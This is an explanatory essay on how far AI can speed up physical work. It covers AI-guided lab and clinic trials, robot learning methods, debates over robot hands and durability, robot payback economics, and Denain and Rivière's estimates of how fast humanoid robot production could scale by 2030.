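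This was a weak version of AI-directed human labour, since the chatbots mostly just answered questions and had no view of people working. Choosing a DNA sequence is also computer work, which AI has become much better at since mid-2025. A repeat with current models and a camera over each bench would be a much better test of the tenfold estimate.

In a trial at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, OpenAI's GPT-4o read clinicians' notes as they typed and flagged possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment without being asked. According to epocrates, the trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Independent reviewers found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and made sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it, which is no significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical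 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports better decisions but unchanged short-term results.

With so few failures, a trial of this size would probably have missed any improvement smaller than about 40%. The benefit of better decisions also depends on treatment that AI can't provide. A clinician at one of these clinics credits the tool with catching a child's condition she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). The child still had to see a specialist and may need surgery.

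*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, describes what an AI assistant for factory assembly or maintenance would need to do. It would have to keep its place when someone interrupts the job, tell a harmless variation from a mistake, find the right local version of the procedure, and give short instructions that don't block the worker's view. The survey recommends judging these systems by completion time, rework, the share of jobs done right the first time, and the strain on workers. Those measurements would also show whether AI can help an average worker perform nearly as well as the best.

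Some scientists already use AI informally for physical work. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a researcher who studies primates in remote places describes using AI to help build equipment on the spot, and a psychology student describes using ChatGPT to diagnose faults in virtual-reality equipment before paying a specialist. Uses like these avoid trips and delays, a benefit that a trial of a single skill would not measure.

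### Delays that better planning can shorten

For "AI in Science: Early Insights" (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a larger backlog doesn't prove that testing has slowed down. But growing backlogs are what we would expect from the weak-link argument when ideas become easier to produce and experiments don't become easier to run.

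How much AI can shorten a project depends on why the project takes so long. Suppose an experiment takes 36 weeks because it needs six rounds, each with two weeks of planning and four weeks of waiting for cells to grow. If planning became instant, the experiment would take 24 weeks. If better planning also cut the number of rounds to three, it would take 12 weeks, even though the cells would grow no faster. Similarly, novices with AI in the laboratory trial needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully.

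Organising a trial can take longer than the experiment itself. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, but METR reports that the whole project took four people more than a year, including time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Four new frontier AI models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The Kenyan trial followed each patient for 14 days, yet its results came out about a year after the last patients enrolled. AI could do much of the design, analysis and writing, though volunteers and ethics committees would still need time to decide.

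AI can save less time when testing drugs for slow diseases. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. AI might find suitable patients sooner, process their results as they arrive, and choose better drugs so that fewer trials fail. But to learn whether a drug is still safe and effective after a year, somebody has to take it for a year. Researchers could instead rely on an early sign that predicts the later result, but they would first need long-term results to show that the sign is reliable. Regulators could also accept less evidence, at some risk to patients.

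Construction could speed up more. Forethought says a new factory currently takes one to two years to build, though very ambitious projects have taken less than a year. AI could order parts earlier, keep crews from waiting for one another and catch mistakes before they require rework. Concrete would still need time to harden. Cutting two years to under one would be a large gain, but far less than tenfold.

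Robot makers face the same mixture of delays. AI might design a replacement for Lee's worn-out elbow motor overnight, but engineers would still have to find out how long it lasts. They could fit five years of eight-hour shifts into 20 months by running the motor day and night. They could get an answer sooner by overloading it, provided it wore out the same way as in normal use.

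## Will AI that can do computer work also be able to do physical work?

AI can raise physical output by directing people, but only up to the limit of what people can do. Further growth requires machines that do the physical work themselves, which need both a suitable body and something to control it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that robot bodies have been good enough for decades and that an AI able to do all computer work could control them. Timothy Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks think the bodies are also inadequate. If they are right, engineers will still need years to improve hands, motors and batteries after AI has taken over office work.

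### Moravec's paradox

People who expect capable robots to come late often cite Moravec's paradox, which the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" (quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*). In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

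Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been getting better at perceiving and moving for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Picking up a cup feels effortless because human brains are extremely good at it, but they are bad at algebra, which is why it feels hard and why a machine doesn't have to be very good at it to do better than a person.

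A skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for computers, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that for evolution to refine a skill, the skill must also have strongly affected survival and reproduction, as seeing and moving did. Communication was under less of this pressure, because being good at it is little use to an animal if the rest of its species is bad at it.

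Erdil also argues that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Genes must therefore supply the brain's design and its way of learning, and each child has to learn from experience how to use its hands. If so, a robot that learns less efficiently than a child might make up for it with more experience, as language models did with text.

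Erdil argued that people underestimate physical skills because nearly everyone has them. We judge a task to be hard when the best people are far better at it than the rest, as in mathematical research, and easy when most people do it about equally well. He therefore expected AI to automate research mathematics and software engineering early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons late. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in the late group because their jobs, though mostly done face to face, don't demand unusual dexterity.

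AI's progress since he wrote that in December 2024 fits the forecast well. By August 2026, AI was producing original proofs on long-standing open problems and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes, but plumbers had seen no comparable change in their work.

Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers (playing tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting hit songs). AI researchers find these uninteresting and leave them out, so the tasks they discuss seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of a task hard for computers until performance improved sharply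 around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

The paradox can therefore help explain why chatbots came before robot plumbers, but it does not predict how many years apart they should be. It is more useful for predicting how fast AI will be at a task once it can do it, as Erdil (2025) does in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step online research. If this advantage keeps shrinking, the first AIs that can control a robot as well as a person may not be much faster than a person.

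### How robots learn to move

Most of the recent progress in robotics has come from vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to recognise a mug and to understand "put the mug in the sink". They add a module that turns the model's output into movement commands, such as the positions of each joint over the next second. The robot moves, its cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

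Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's description of the usual method. A person either moves one robot by hand while an identical robot copies it, or wears a headset and holds controllers. They repeat a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Holson thinks this works for towels and T-shirts because folding them needs little force, no sense of touch and precision of only one to three centimetres.

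Robots can also learn from data that other robots collected. The company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from the kind of mobile robot it would later control. The training data also included pictures and text from the web, recordings from other kinds of robots, and recordings from stationary robots in many different homes. In tests with familiar kinds of objects, the full model followed instructions correctly 86% of the time. That fell to 74% without the recordings from other kinds of robots, and to 66% without the recordings from stationary robots in homes. Leaving out the web data made no difference in this test.

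Other methods need fewer human operators. According to Brooks, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were relying in 2025 on video of people doing everyday tasks. Developers also let robots practise in simulation, where mistakes do no harm, though the skills don't always transfer to real objects. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a method for learning by trial and error, which can in principle make a robot more skilled than the people it imitated. The company's newer model, π0.7, also learns from failed attempts, which engineers label as failures and keep. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a second model gives π0.7 pictures of intermediate goals.

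All of these methods are short of data. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements, or about 50 years of full-time work. A large language model may learn from ten trillion words, which would take a person reading full time more than 300,000 years to read.

Coefficient Giving also considers data the main constraint. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects were trained with only about 1% as much computing power as the leading models in other fields. Running the models may not take an extreme amount of computing power either. Erdil estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Bara's late date for physical automation was based on a figure of 10²¹ operations for an hour of physical work, which is nearly 30 times Erdil's highest estimate for everything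 a brain does in an hour.

The data shortage could end quickly once robots are useful enough for companies to buy them in large numbers. If 10,000 robots each worked 100 hours a week, they would record ten times as much data each week as Xiaomi's whole collection, although much of it would be repetitive. But more data may not be enough. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the methods that worked for language don't work for robots. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics calls relying on more data fundamentally flawed.

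### The case that control is the main obstacle

Binder argues that remote work already requires most of the skills needed to control a robot. To do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, an AI would need spatial reasoning, the ability to predict how objects behave, real-time control and continual learning. An AI with those skills could operate a machine if given access to one.

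He supports the claim about bodies by pointing to machines that people control from a distance. Operators have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with submersibles and performed surgery with robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Even crude hands can do a lot. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A robot wouldn't always need a hand, because engineers could mount a drill or a welding torch directly on its arm.

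The argument is weakest on real-time control. An engineer can think about a drawing for several minutes, but a robot has a fraction of a second to react when a plate starts to slip. Binder's conclusion is still nearly true by definition if "every remote job" is taken literally. A person can operate a distant robot from a computer, so that is a remote job too, and an AI that could do every remote job would do it as well as a person. But most forecasts are about a narrower set of jobs. An AI could meet the AI Futures Project's milestones for coding, research and white-collar work without being able to steer a robot arm.

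Remote operation also helps show whether a robot is limited by its software or its hardware. If a human operator can't do a task with the robot, the cause must be its hardware, the connection or the operator's lack of practice. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, its model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. It had learned to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade robots, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). It succeeded 80% of the time, and The Decoder reports that experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms. The model therefore roughly matched human control of an unfamiliar robot on this task, but the operators would probably have improved with practice, so the test doesn't show the most that those arms could do.

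In her debate with Lee, Cotra also said that robots are probably limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, she said, but the robots weren't very useful. She expects physical automation to develop the way computer automation did. Programmers first wrote special-purpose systems for arithmetic and chess, and broad training later produced systems that learned to code, hold conversations and write essays at around the same time. In physical work, factory arms and self-driving cars would be the special-purpose systems.

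In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight employees with no robotics expertise into two teams and gave each team a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot's sensors, which the other team found so difficult that the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

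In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks less than a year later with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took just under 10 minutes in total on the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics.

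Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but controlled the push poorly. People steering by hand could control the push after some practice, because they noticed when the ball went off course and adjusted. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself. This shows that the robot's body was good enough and that the missing part was control, as Binder and Cotra would expect.

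Project Fetch is weaker evidence about work that needs hands. The robot came able to walk, so Opus 4.7 never had to work out how to move its legs. Nudging a beach ball also takes far less precision than threading a cable through a wall.

### Touch and fine control of force

Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to take over manual jobs within decades. He has been building robots for decades, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

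The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force. Lee made a similar point to Cotra, that dancing is fairly easy for a robot but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes just the right amount of force.

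Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles with the matches, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

The videos are weaker evidence than they first appear. The woman had learned to handle matches with full feeling and had no time to adapt to losing some of it, yet she still lit the match. However, she could feel with the rest of her hand, so a robot with only cameras would be worse off. A machine that worked at a quarter of a person's speed but ran day and night would do 42 hours of human work in a week. When a reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, Brooks replied that speed wasn't his point. He thinks current methods won't teach robots such tasks at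 all.

His reason is that machine learning has succeeded where engineers already had good ways to record and encode the data. Speech recognition, for example, used techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep the parts of a sound that a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A video of someone tying a knot doesn't show how hard they are pulling. One group working on the problem, at MIT, attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel the forces at their joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

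Language models are an awkward precedent for Brooks. He acknowledges that experts had long expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well, and that language models managed without it. One of his readers asked whether robots might likewise learn dexterity from enough video. Others suggested replacing human-like touch with different sensors, or pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she couldn't do most factory or nursing jobs, and that a person without touch can't find the right object in a bag by feel. But he didn't object to other sensors. He claimed only that ordinary cameras would not be enough, so his argument allows that a robot with better sensors could learn the same tasks.

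In September 2025, Brooks cited 15 tasks that Holson had proposed for a "humanoid robot Olympics". An eight-year-old could do all of them, including hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and, for a robot, cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. Three months later, in a post called "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics", Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult handling tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods can't teach dexterity. But the company gave its model extra training for the challenge, and employers would want a robot to do new tasks without it. Brooks had also complained that robot hands do badly outside the one task shown in a demonstration video.

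### Batteries, wear and repair

Lee thinks endurance is a bigger problem for robots than hands. He told Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. This is close to Binder's view that simple grippers can do a lot. But Lee sees a big gap between a prototype and a robot that can do a worker's job. He imagines a robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build one that is as energy efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

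The amount of labor a robot saves depends partly on how often it breaks down and how long each repair takes. Suppose each robot replaces one full-time worker, breaks down once a week and needs eight hours of a technician's time. One technician could then look after five robots, so the employer would still need a fifth as many workers as before. If the robots broke down every ten weeks, one technician could look after 50. Better AI could help by spotting worn parts early or by having robots repair one another, but somebody would still have to make the replacement motors.

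Battery life matters more for machines that move around than for factory robot arms, which can run on mains power. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) reports that Agility's latest robots charge faster and work longer between charges than earlier ones, though their high cost still limits sales.

Falls are another problem for walking robots. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its metal legs can hit someone very hard. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. In the comments, someone who appeared to work for Agility said its robots could already work in areas closed to people, and that a version safe enough to work beside people in industry was about 24 months away. Brooks replied that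 he doubted the timeline.

Robots on wheels or bolted to the floor would avoid most of this danger. Binder doesn't expect robots to look like people, and mines and factories could grow without humanoid robots. Safety around people matters much more in care work, where a robot would have to lift a frail person out of bed. People could therefore still be doing the nursing long after factories had automated, even if AI could control factory robots and nursing robots equally well.

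### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots had improved quickly by late 2026, but they were still unreliable at unfamiliar tasks. In January, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had predicted that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability that year. In October, according to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review found that the most advanced robots could do complex tasks they had seen before but were highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

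Measures of how well AI can control robots vary greatly with the test. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink in homes it had never seen, though not always on the first try, as *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* reports. In the company's own tests with familiar kinds of objects, it succeeded 83% of the time. On a public benchmark called MolmoSpaces, the same model scored 20.5%, according to figures from the company Multiverse Computing in AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Multiverse was promoting its own compressed version, which scored 30.8%, so it had a reason to choose a test where the original did badly. π0.5 dates from April 2025 and is no longer Physical Intelligence's best model.

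Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, performs as well as the company's earlier specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. *π0.7* (2026) also reports the first signs that the model can combine skills from different tasks to do something new. For example, without being trained to do so, it nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. In an earlier air-fryer experiment, the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*.

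The air-fryer result is some of the best evidence for Binder's view. The robot did better because its instructions were clearer, while its body and trained skills stayed the same. Writing clear instructions is computer work, so a better language model could presumably do it for many robots at once.

Videos of robots are much weaker evidence. Black says that when humanoids dance or do backflips on stage, usually a person is controlling them remotely or they are following a fixed program. Paid work is harder to fake, and robots with general-purpose AI were still doing little of it. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that in October 2026 Physical Intelligence was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue.

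Its partners do have robots working for customers. In a laundry, a robot running the company's π0.6 model worked without help 92% of the time, and in a warehouse another packed 165 items an hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If robots need help 8% of the time, one remote operator could look after at most 12, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. At 165 items an hour, the packing robot would fail about once every 36 minutes even if 99% of its attempts succeeded.

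In an account published by Physical Intelligence, one of the partner companies says that each new model has made its robots faster and more reliable at customers' sites and reduced the strain on its remote intervention team. These gains came from better control, which supports Cotra's view of what has held robots back so far. They don't settle Lee's objection, because robots that still need frequent help with their tasks provide little evidence of how long their motors last under heavy use.

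Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes more recent uses. On a commercial job in Utah, a wheel loader with nobody on board scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck. The robot maker Almond spent four days adapting a model so that its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. The partners improve their robots in much the same way whatever the task. They record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. Most of the robots get their instructions from a distant data centre, and some have had trouble with their internet connections.

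Four days is much quicker than programming an industrial arm by hand, but an economy has many thousands of physical tasks, and people still collect the demonstrations for each one. The announcement also gives no success rates or repair records. Agility, which listed its shares in November 2026, may provide better figures on durability. Black expects the company's quarterly updates to include mechanical problems and comparisons with human workers.

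## How fast could robots be built?

Even if engineers solved the remaining problems of control and wear, and a robot could do most manual jobs, factories would still have to make millions of robots before the economy changed much. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long that would take. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion without help from a superintelligence, and they leave out robots that build other robots.

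### Robot output today

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that extrapolation, because it's much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work, so current demand is a poor guide to how many a factory owner would buy. Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security. Robotic arms have worked in factories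 for decades, and their output grows by only about 9% a year, although growth sped up in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

Humanoid output has kept growing fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Compared with the average quarter in the first half, that implies doubling about every eight months.

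Other counts differ widely. The research firm IDC put world shipments for the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). According to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), a Chinese industry report put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. For example, the Chinese maker Unitree leaves wheeled machines out of its own total, while Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, which makes a two-armed robot on wheels.

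Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of shipments in the first half were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Even in industry, most projects were still trials in the third quarter. Counterpoint had forecast in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of installations in 2027. If their share quadruples that quickly, it will be much better evidence that the robots are useful than another doubling of the total.

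### How quickly a robot would pay for itself

Employers would order robots by the million if each one soon saved more than it cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. The robot costs as much as 1,000 hours of labour, which it would complete in about six weeks at 168 hours a week.

The price is realistic too. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized humanoid, Optimus, for $20,000. The largest maker, AgiBot, took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that time, so it can't have charged more than about $31,000 each on average. Unitree made 387 million yuan (about $58 million) in profit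 in the first nine months of the year, so at least one big maker doesn't rely on selling at a loss.

Binder's other assumptions are more generous. His robot works as fast as a person, never stops to recharge or for repairs, and needs no supervision. Without those assumptions, the payback time in weeks is

price / [hours worked per week × (speed × hourly cost of labour − hourly running cost)]

where speed is 1 for a robot that works as fast as a person. The table keeps Binder's price and labour cost and changes the rest. Its running costs cover only the pay of a human operator, also at $30 an hour.

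| How the robot works | Hours per week | Speed | Running cost per hour | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's case | 168 | 1 | $0 | 6 weeks |
| Stops for charging and repairs | 100 | 1 | $0 | 10 weeks |
| Also works at half speed | 100 | 0.5 | $0 | 20 weeks |
| Also shares an operator with two other robots | 100 | 0.5 | $10 | 60 weeks |
| Shares an operator with only one other robot | 100 | 0.5 | $15 | never |
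| Works one daytime shift at half speed, unsupervised | 40 | 0.5 | $0 | 50 weeks |

The supervision a robot needs can matter more than its price. A robot that works at half a person's speed and takes up half of an operator's time saves nothing, even if it is free. Robots also take longer to repay their price where labour is cheap. Binder's ideal robot would take 7 to 14 weeks at American labourers' pay of $13 to $26 an hour, and more than a year where labour costs $3 an hour.

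The robot also has to last long enough to earn back its price. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In a month of nonstop work at human speed, a robot would replace about $22,000 of labour, which is less than Binder's $30,000 price. But a robot that lasted five years would be a very good investment even if it took 60 weeks to pay for itself. The six-week payback time is therefore a best case, and the demand surge that Denain and Rivière consider doesn't depend on it.

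### How fast output grew in past emergencies

To estimate how factories would respond to such a surge, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. They compared how fast output grew before and after demand jumped, using a yearly multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's).

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
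| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| Small attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand surge raises the multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times. Rubber is well above that range, but the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. Drones are below it, which is surprising because they also describe drone production growing from small workshops to more than two million a year.

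For robotic arms, the multiplier would rise from 1.09 to between 1.5 and 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months instead of every eight years. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. This roughly fits the count for the third quarter of 2026, which amounts to about 64,000 a year. Doubling every ten months from that level would bring output to 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. If the surge came then and lasted three years, output would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

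It's unclear whether relying on wartime examples makes this estimate too high or too low. A robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, so investors would put up more money. But in the 1940s governments ordered car makers to stop making cars, and they might not do that to get robots built.

### Building the factories

The historical comparison doesn't show which inputs might run short, so Denain and Rivière also worked out what factories would need. In China, a company with unlimited money could probably build and equip a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months.

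Tesla has since tried a conversion in Fremont, California. It stopped making two car models there in early May 2026 and was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. But Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year because parts of the design were still changing. In December he said large-scale production would begin around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Tesla converted the building about as fast as Denain and Rivière would expect, but then had to wait for a finished design. Their scenario leaves out that wait because it starts with a robot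 that already works.

Space and workers are smaller obstacles. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They assume that Agility's factory will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. That is a big assumption, since the factory now makes 150 to 500, but car plants already make about as many vehicles per square foot as this assumes for robots. Denain and Rivière also estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

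### The parts that could run out

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Small electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

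A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière analyse includes six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. Suppliers make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. That is enough of each type for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly ten times the output that Counterpoint expects for 2026. The true limit is lower, because makers of other machines need reducers too.

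Better hands would need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or motorised joints, in each hand. If most companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple, and suppliers might not be able to make enough of the tiny ones for fingers. Denain and Rivière argue that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands. Tesla's experience suggests that counting parts may overstate the supply. In September, Lambert reported that Tesla's suppliers were struggling to maintain quality at higher volumes, and a month later Tesla's engineers still had doubts about the reliability of the custom gears.

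Suppliers can expand production. Reducers need precision of thousandths of a millimetre, far coarser than computer chips, and don't require a clean room. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than the Japanese firms that used to dominate. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge, and think it could rise 10 to 30 times with one.

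Other parts would then become scarce. Suppliers now make enough torque sensors, and enough of the encoders that measure a joint's position, for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Building ten million humanoids a year would require them to raise output of planetary and cycloidal reducers 20-fold, sensors and encoders eightfold, and servo motors more than twofold. The last three figures may be too high, because public data on these parts are poor and probably miss some production.

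### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to estimate the yearly production rates that factories would reach by the end of 2030, again assuming that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or central estimate | Hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
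| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. They are still far above forecasts that don't assume a surge. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Japan's government aims to add about 10 million robots of all kinds by 2040, according to TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan*. At the top of the plausible range, the world's factories would make that many humanoids in one year.

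*AI 2027* is more optimistic still. Its factories reach a million robots a month only a year after Denain and Rivière's surge would begin. Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids stays below that rate even after three years. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because *AI 2027* has a superintelligence in charge and includes many kinds of robots. But in Denain and Rivière's forecast, building factories would take up most of that first year.

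### From millions of robots to a billion

Even ten million robots a year would be few compared with the number of people who do physical work, which Denain and Rivière put in the billions. If production stayed at that rate, building one robot for each of a billion workers would take a century.

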